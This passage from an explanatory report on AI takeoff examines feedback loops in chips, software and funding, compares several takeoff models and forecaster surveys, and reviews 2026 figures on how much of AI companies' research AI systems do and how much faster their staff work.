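Chip production has the best odds because robots and factories can copy themselves. If one set of robots and factories can build a second set in two years, the two sets can build two more in the next two years, which gives steady exponential growth with r at exactly 1. Any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1. Scarcer raw materials would push it down, but Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise concludes that self-replicating machines would have a dramatic effect on growth, even if AI automated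 only production.

This kind of acceleration could still be slow. If each doubling makes the robots 10 per cent more productive, successive doublings take 2, 1.8 and 1.65 years, and it takes about 20 years before production is doubling ten times as fast as it did at first. Human population grew through a similar loop, since more people could farm more land and find better ways to farm it. The population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

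Forethought gives an AI-technology explosion about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating and a full-stack explosion about 90 per cent. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough to drive acceleration would be about 83 per cent for the first two and 97 per cent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the loops share weaknesses. All its estimates also exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the true chances are lower still.

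### Two loops that would fade alone

Two feedback loops can also accelerate together when neither could alone. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. If research effort doubles in both fields, software becomes 1.62 times as efficient and chips become 1.52 times as good. Either gain alone less than doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress slows. Together, they multiply the number by 2.46, so progress accelerates. This is why Forethought adds the r values, which here sum to 1.3, above the threshold of 1.

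Even if the combined loop is strong enough for AI progress to accelerate, progress could slow down for years first, and the sum does not show how long. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in six months and research effort adds up without losses (λ is 1). With no new chips, the next three doublings take about 8, 11 and 15 months. If better chips arrive only after three years, software progress will by then have slowed to about a third of its original pace.

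### The innovation network

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model an innovation network, a set of sectors in which ideas get harder to find but discoveries in one sector help researchers in the others. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help software researchers run experiments. The work is not independent of Forethought's estimates, because Davidson works at Forethought and the 2025 note drew on mathematics by two of the paper's co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

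Cunningham and colleagues explain the condition for acceleration with a matrix, a grid of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when another sector, or the same one, improves by 1 per cent. An invented example has two sectors:

| | Software 1 per cent better | Chips 1 per cent better |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress speeds up by | 0.8 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
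| Chip progress speeds up by | 0.3 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

If only software improves, each 1 per cent gain speeds up software progress by 0.8 per cent. Progress speeds up by less than software improves, so software's percentage growth rate falls. The same happens if only chips improve, because each 1 per cent gain speeds up chip progress by 0.7 per cent. But suppose software gets 4 per cent better and chips get 3 per cent better. Software progress then speeds up by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4 per cent, and chip progress by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. Each speed-up is 1.1 times the improvement in that technology, so both growth rates rise.

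This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. For any number of sectors, growth accelerates on its own if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In this example, it would be 0.8 if the two sectors didn't help each other.

Money adds another channel. More capable AI produces more output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that when the economic loop is included, the condition becomes:

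algorithm loop + training loop + research compute loop > 1

In the algorithm loop, better AI finds better algorithms. In the training loop, income from AI pays for more training compute and data. In the research compute loop, that income pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in capability raises income by 0.5 per cent, and the compute and data this buys raise capability by a further 0.25 per cent. The training loop then contributes 0.25. If the algorithm loop contributes 0.6 and the research compute loop 0.2, the total is 1.05. Growth accelerates because the total exceeds 1, whereas the algorithm loop alone would fade.

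Income can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company. Cunningham and colleagues say the company version of the feedback loop is plainly already happening, since AI firms spend their growing revenue on chips. One company can do this without much effect on chip prices, but if the whole industry does it while supply is tight, some of the extra money goes into higher prices instead of more compute.

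The economic loop is also slower than the algorithm loop. Customers have to find uses for a new model before they pay much for it, and that money then buys more chips only after the delays of the chip production loop. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for data centres before the revenue arrives.

### Explosive growth within six years

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth and 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect of each further percentage point therefore rises steeply near the threshold. Chip research matters most relative to its size, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much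 to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

This result depends heavily on how tasks combine. The model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so no human task ever limits total output. If AI does 13 per cent of a sector's tasks a million times over while people do the rest as before, output rises about sixfold. If the tasks could not replace each other at all, output would rise by at most 15 per cent, even after people moved to the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI. They find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the six-year figure does not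 account for the bottlenecks.

The time is also short because growth starts out fast. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI, where compute and algorithms improve severalfold a year. In equations of this type, a quantity that starts out growing at 2 per cent a year takes 50 times as long to reach infinity as one that starts at 100 per cent, if the feedback is equally strong. Davidson and colleagues say that reaching infinity can take many decades when the feedback is only just above the threshold.

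The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which is the most disputed point. The paper lists physical constraints on building compute among the factors that will determine whether and how fast growth accelerates. If a chip factory takes three years to build, only two generations of factories can be built in six years. The simulation is good evidence that weak loops across an economy can reinforce a strong one in software, but not that the world could build the necessary chips by a particular date.

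### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the latest quarter Epoch AI counted.

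The total stock of chips shows a similar slowdown. Emberson earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that it grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Newer chips run finished models better than their raw calculating speed suggests, so the potential AI workforce can grow faster than the compute available for experiments.

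None of these figures shows the chip loops accelerating so far. They also suggest that the world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than frontier training compute, which grows four to five times a year. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company uses a larger share of it, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But a company that started with 5 per cent of the world's AI compute would need all of it in about five years if its needs grew 4.5-fold a year and supply grew 2.5-fold.

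Making more AI chips also requires more than one kind of factory. Manufacturers join processors to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, rather than processors. An AI that only improved processor production would not have increased the number of finished chips that year. Supply can still rise quickly where capacity exists. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

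### Whether the economy could pay for it

Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that producing compute at an accelerating pace would require dramatic economic changes. If spending doubled every year from that level, it would reach $16 trillion after four years, more than a tenth of today's world output. Spending growth will have to slow unless AI makes the economy grow fast enough to support it.

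The largest buyers are already near the limit of what they can pay for out of current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Outside money lets the economic loop grow faster than revenue alone would allow, but investors may stop providing it if they lose confidence before the revenue arrives.

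Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. This demand should help AI companies raise money, but every chip that serves a customer is unavailable for experiments. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, describes the resulting strain on companies that must keep paying for new research cycles while building infrastructure for customers.

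Better chips could ease the funding limit. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, compute supply could grow 2.5-fold a year with spending growing only about 1.8-fold. If AI-designed chips multiplied compute per dollar by 2.5 every year, supply could grow at that rate with no growth in spending. The funding limit is therefore strongest when the chip technology loop is weak and customers are slow to adopt AI, because then compute doesn't get cheaper, and the economy doesn't grow, fast enough to ease it.

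### Electricity and permission

More chips also need more electricity. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of New York state. If AI used 30 gigawatts today and its computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year with no gain in energy efficiency, it would need about 470 gigawatts after three years, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the total, but the grid would still need power stations, transmission lines and connections to new sites, all of which take time to build.

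AI could help plan these projects, and robots might one day build them faster, but the projects would still need permission. Residents near a proposed data centre can object to its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, and a local refusal can delay a site for longer than it takes to train a new model. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital as possible limits on compute, and say that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the deployment of AI even after it met the technical conditions for acceleration.

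A software explosion would be the least exposed to such limits because it could use existing data centres, while a full-stack explosion would be the most exposed because it needs land, mines, factories and power lines on a huge scale. Forethought expects a full-stack explosion to favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which are willing and able to expand their industry quickly. Since 2022, however, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Local opposition in America might therefore move construction abroad instead of stopping it, but AI companies would have to wait for new sites and power supplies.

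## Models and forecasts of rapid and gradual scenarios

Delays in building chip factories and power lines matter less if software can keep improving without new ones. That depends on how much software progress is limited by experiments, training time and the work left to people. Several forecasters have built models that combine these limits and simulate a whole takeoff. Like Tadepalli, they give each uncertain input a range and run the model on thousands of combinations. The share of runs that end in an explosion therefore depends on the chosen ranges, many of which are guesses.

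### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He divides the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI by the rate at which the effective compute of the largest training run grows through better algorithms, cheaper computing and higher spending. His best guess is that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

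The report builds up its answer in steps.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI's help with research and its effect on the economy | 5 |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

AI's own contribution makes the largest difference, cutting 12 years to five. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, guesses that AI able to do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive work could also do 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks in AI research. That would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and the effect would grow as AI took over more tasks. A tenth of the model's runs finish in less than ten months, and another tenth take more than 12 years.

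Davidson shows how his forecast changes when he varies one input, the amount of compute it would have taken to train AI for all cognitive work with 2020 algorithms.

| Calculations needed with 2020 algorithms | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 (his central estimate) | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 10^31 | 40 per cent | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |

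A lower requirement shortens the distance from 20 to 100 per cent, because that distance can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to 100 per cent. It also makes progress across that distance faster. If AI is easy to build, the largest training run will still use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a company can quickly scale up its training runs by using a larger share.

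The distance is the weakest part of the model. One argument for a short distance compares humans with chimpanzees, which could not do 20 per cent of human jobs even with ideal training. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times the compute. But AI is good at different things from people. Davidson notes that machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, mostly in farming, without coming close to doing everything. If AI comes to do 20 per cent of tasks in a similar way, the remaining tasks could be far harder and takeoff could last decades. The model also leaves out training data and the delays in putting a new system to work.

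Davidson expects superintelligence within another year. Scott Alexander quotes a rough calculation behind this on the blog Astral Codex Ten. By the time AI can do all cognitive work, doubling the quality of AI software might take 4 million years of one researcher's time. But the chips that trained the AI could run 100 million copies of it, which would do that work within about a month. The calculation assumes that all 100 million copies can do useful research at once, which Trammell challenges.

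Alexander also tried different settings on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Most changes moved the date of the explosion but did not prevent it. The explosion disappeared when he made extra researchers almost useless or made human and physical bottlenecks almost impossible to overcome. It also disappeared under the website's "conservative" settings, even after he restored those two inputs to normal, and he could not tell which other input was responsible.

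Davidson's model has already been wrong about timing. He expected investment in AI to take off around 2034 and put the median date for AI able to do all cognitive work at 2043. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. With newer data, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Davidson and Houlden's software model

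Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts where the 2023 model ends, with AI that can do all AI research. They assume that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally good AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that from then on the stock of chips stays fixed and people never pause the work to check it.

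Software first doubles in three months divided by the initial speed-up. After that,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r measures the returns to research labour, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can do on those chips.

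The model measures its results in years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of that progress came from software and half from compute. Without new chips, making three years of progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements.

| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress | 57 per cent of runs | 41 per cent |
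| At least 10 years of progress | 18 per cent of runs | 12 per cent |

Their equations also show how much each input matters. The next table gives the progress in the first year after AI takes over the research, with one input at a time set to each end of its range and the others kept at their medians. It counts eight doublings of software as one year of overall progress, which follows from their assumptions.

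| Input | Low, median and high values | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2, 8 and 32 times | 1, 4 and 7 |
| Returns to research labour, r | 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 | 1, 4 and 11 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6, 11 and 16 years of progress | 3, 4 and 5 |

At the low end for r or for the initial speed-up, overall progress is no faster than before even though AI does all the research, because software progress has to make up for the missing growth in chips. At the high end for r, software reaches its limit within the year. Changing p makes little difference when r is 1.2, because the doubling time then changes slowly.

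Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up mainly on people's guesses. Five researchers guessed how much faster overall progress would be with 900 times the labour. Their answers ranged from two to 20 times faster. The typical answer was five, which implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the implied software speed-up rose to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

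Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI with human learning. They guess that the first AI able to do all the research will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning is probably far from ideal too, because the brain has around 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, much of it unrelated to AI research. They guess that software could become 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as human learning. They call this input especially uncertain, although it affects the chance of ten years of progress much more than the chance of three.

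A more serious weakness is the assumption that labour can always make up for a shortage of experimental compute, at an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity were lower, with ρ at −0.4 and half the weight on compute, the formula for compute bottlenecks would limit software progress to 5.7 times its previous speed. Since software accounts for half of overall progress, a company with a fixed stock of chips could then make at most about 2.9 years of overall progress in one year. The outcome that occurs in 57 per cent of runs would be impossible.

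Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. They attribute the rise mainly to the more favourable values they chose for r and the limits of software. They chose these values because this version starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain.

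### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and soon becomes superintelligent. Its takeoff model estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. In the model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70 per cent as long as the one before.

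The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced this model in December 2025. The new model divides takeoff into three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. Better coding lets a company run more experiments with its chips. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, because AI chooses experiments better and learns more from them. The model multiplies the number of experiments by their value to get research effort, which improves the algorithms. The company's supply of chips also keeps growing.

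Once coding is automated, more coding labour soon stops helping because experiments have to wait for chips. The speed of the last stage then depends mainly on taste. If taste is the only thing improving,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. If m were 27 per cent higher, the doublings would stop getting longer. Taste would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as in the median case for each doubling to take 70 per cent as long as the last, as in the *AI 2027* model.

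With Lifland's inputs, taste alone is enough for acceleration in 38 per cent of runs, and 17 per cent are at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. Growth in chips can still make takeoff quick when taste alone would not. AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year in 26 per cent of runs, and in less than three years in 43 per cent. The group defines superintelligence as AI that, in almost all cognitive work, leads the best human by twice as much as the best human leads a typical professional. In his own forecast, Lifland raises the one-year figure to 30 per cent and the three-year figure to 60 per cent, partly because the model doesn't include AI's help with making chips.

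Research taste is also the model's weakest point, because tests of it have given such different results. The group estimated how fast AI's taste would improve from how fast AI moved through the human range on other measures. In the model, a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the taste of a typical one. If the pattern held for an AI three times as far above the human median as that researcher, the AI would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as a typical researcher's, but nobody knows whether experiments that valuable exist.

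The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put the automation of coding about three to five years later than its original model. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of the effect of AI assistance, because the original model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a programming error. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

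These dates depend strongly on a disputed assumption about how AI's time horizon grows, so the model is more useful for comparing trends than for predicting when takeoff will happen. Kokotajlo assumes superexponential growth because AI should eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length. When he assumed ordinary exponential growth instead, the forecast for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster trend seen since AI companies scaled up reinforcement learning changed the forecast to 2030.

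In mid-2026 the group began to rely more on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift at the leading companies is 2, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when uplift reaches 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months. If uplift today were only 1.2, the gain would start at 0.2 and take about 33 months to reach 19.

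The mid-2026 version also includes the time needed to train new AI models, which makes very fast takeoffs less common. One contributor gave a 25 per cent chance that other sequential steps, which the forecasting model leaves out, would stretch the final stages to at least six months.

The main outside criticism is that the model is too complicated to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight inputs instead of 33. In this version, AI never fully automates coding or develops superhuman research taste. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI still does more than 99 per cent of AI research by late 2032 in the median run. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. A very large increase in research therefore depends on continued growth in the supply of compute, but not on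 the most disputed parts of the bigger model.

### Comparing the three

| | Davidson's 2023 model (Open Philanthropy) | Davidson and Houlden (Forethought) | AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period simulated | From AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work to AI able to do all of it | After AI can do all AI research | From today's AI to superintelligence |
| Main result | About 3 years | 57 per cent chance of 3 years' progress in one | 43 per cent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within 3 years |
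| Held fixed or left out | Data and deployment delays | Growth in chips, human checks | AI's help with making chips, separate limits on data |
| Bottlenecks included | Tasks AI can't do, chips, money, harder ideas | Harder ideas, crowding, limits of software | Coding, research taste, experimental compute, training time since mid-2026 |
| What would make takeoff gradual | A much harder final stretch of automation | Low r, a small initial speed-up or a firm compute bottleneck | Slow improvement in research taste |

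The main results are compatible because they cover different periods. AI could take three years to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive work and then make three years' worth of progress in the following year. The models are not independent, however. Davidson worked on two of them, and he and Houlden used interviews from *AI 2027* to estimate the initial speed-up. All three also use versions of the Jones growth model, so an error in it would affect every result.

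The models differ on how hard it is to get round bottlenecks, which they represent with the parameter ρ. Alexander reports that Davidson set ρ at −0.5 in 2023. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0, and the AI Futures Model has a median of about −0.16. In the simple formula with fixed compute and equal weights, Davidson's 2023 value would limit research to four times its present pace, the AI Futures Model's median would limit it to almost 90 times, and a value of 0 would impose no limit. The 2023 model and the AI Futures Model soften the effect by letting the stock of chips grow. Better evidence on ρ would therefore narrow the range of forecasts more than another simulation built on the same guesses.

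None of the models includes every bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden leave out the period in which people still do some of the research. Tadepalli modeled that period and found that half of the simulated cases led to an explosion, but left out experimental compute. A simulation with both limits would probably produce fewer explosions than a simulation with only one.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can account for limits that a model leaves out, but it is harder to see how they reach their numbers. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the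 six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew about tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow about a millionfold in two years to meet this threshold.

The median probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. The two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027, so these low figures partly reflect the deadline.

Both groups then gave new forecasts on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would become good at long, open-ended research. Success on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected it.

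Even after such a result, both groups thought a threefold acceleration before the deadline was unlikely. The experts gave it a probability above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained very doubtful even then. The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 per cent, and they cited physical barriers and human intervention. METR calls the results suggestive, since there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

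The interviews by Field and colleagues show a similar split by background, with academic researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Yet 17 of the 25 participants described roughly the same route, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One company researcher thought that a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, however, agents did the engineering well but the research badly, which is evidence against that view.

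Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The results help explain why researchers disagree, but they aren't useful for estimating how many hold each view.

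### Individual forecasts

Around the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only explosion is possible at roughly 50 per cent. By this he meant one that raises effective compute at least 500-fold above its trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. In his reasoning, he guessed that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year while compute grew fourfold and useful research labour 1.6-fold, and that compute accounted for 40 per cent of research input. After a reader corrected his arithmetic, these guesses gave a return to labour of 0.9, just too low for acceleration. If algorithms improved fourfold a year instead, the return would be 0.99, almost at the threshold.

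Greenblatt then accepted that doubling training efficiency might be worth two doublings of research labour, because it produces better AI researchers as well as more of them. That would raise the return from 0.9 to about 1.8. His forecast therefore depends mostly on the importance of experimental compute and the value of better researchers compared with more researchers, and nobody has measured either well.

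By 2026 Greenblatt expected powerful AI sooner than he had before. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, he reports seeing AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. These projects had results that are easy to check, so they are better evidence of engineering ability than of research judgement.

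Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts when AI will be able to do AI research, but not how fast progress will then be. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives a probability of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives 30 per cent for 2027 and relies mainly on trends in public benchmarks. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected progress to speed up further.

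According to a summary by daily.dev, Clark thinks AI advances mostly through ordinary engineering, which AI systems can do even if they rarely have radical new ideas. Someone who thinks progress depends on such ideas should give a lower probability than Clark's 60 per cent. That figure is for automation by the end of 2028, which would not by itself imply a rapid takeoff. Multiplying it by Davidson and Houlden's 57 per cent gives about a one-in-three chance that automation arrives by then and is followed by a year with at least three years' progress. The chance would be lower if the first system to automate AI research were too expensive to supply 900 times the research labour.

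Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts his view with that of Lifland, whose median date at the time was around 2031.

In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu supported their case for slower progress by arguing that more horsepower alone did not cause the Industrial Revolution. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change together, and very capable AI would likewise be only one of many changes the economy needs. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside a company that improves its own software.

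Erdil's other objection applies directly to software. In a 2025 piece that Davidson and Houlden cite, he and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold before it stalled. A tenfold gain is only about two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. Davidson and Houlden think several further tenfold gains are likely, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far algorithms can improve without more compute.

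## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most takeoff forecasts rely on guesses about what happens inside a few companies. In 2026, some of those companies published figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let an outside group examine its internal data. Some of these figures are much more direct evidence of a feedback loop than others, because handing a lot of work to AI doesn't necessarily help a company's staff achieve more, and even if it does, the company's models may not improve any faster.

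### How much of the work AI does

AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A stricter measure is the share of research and development that AI completes on its own while people supervise only at a high level. This excludes code that an engineer requests piece by piece and corrects line by line, which the first measure includes. At Anthropic, the stricter measure rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

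Under the second figure, people are still closely involved in most of the work. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. AI does help with the rest, so the total effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because AI makes it easy to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a team still completes the 100 tasks a week it did before, and AI completes 35 extra ones. AI's share of the work is then 26 per cent, but nobody has less to do, and the gain depends entirely on the value of the extra tasks.

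*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures. Todd projects that, if the trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over, which was probably the easiest to delegate.

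When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The figure therefore shows how quickly OpenAI came to rely on coding agents, but not how much of the research they do. OpenAI also told a source used by Chan and colleagues that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google said much the same about its coding, technical design and search for research ideas.

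The companies' own tests suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic also compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made during research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The two findings are compatible because choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good project.

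Progress on such tests is uneven. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and an unreleased model scored 62.8. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

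### How much faster the staff work

Companies usually measure uplift by asking their staff.

| Who reported it | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff using internal models, November 2026 | About 12 times |

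Cunningham and colleagues think the sizes are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. The last figure comes from informal reports cited by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Such reports probably overstate the speedup from AI. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had made them faster. Participants in *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, cite this result as a reason to distrust the figures for Opus 4.5.

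METR (2026) made further criticisms in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. People also find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

People may also report the gain on the tasks for which they use AI, which is larger than the gain in their total output. If AI makes half of an engineer's work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast. Counting lines of code doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that code may not have been eight times as useful.

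The 2025 trial's design also has weaknesses, which have worsened as AI has improved. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he avoided submitting important or daunting tasks, because he might then have had to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more. When METR (2026) repeated the study with newer tools, some developers were now so reluctant to work without AI that the study was missing the tasks and people likely to benefit most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have affected who took part. METR concluded that its newer estimate was probably a lower bound.

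Surveys therefore tend to overstate uplift, and trials increasingly understate it. Neither measures how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is, which is what matters most for takeoff.

### How fast the models improve

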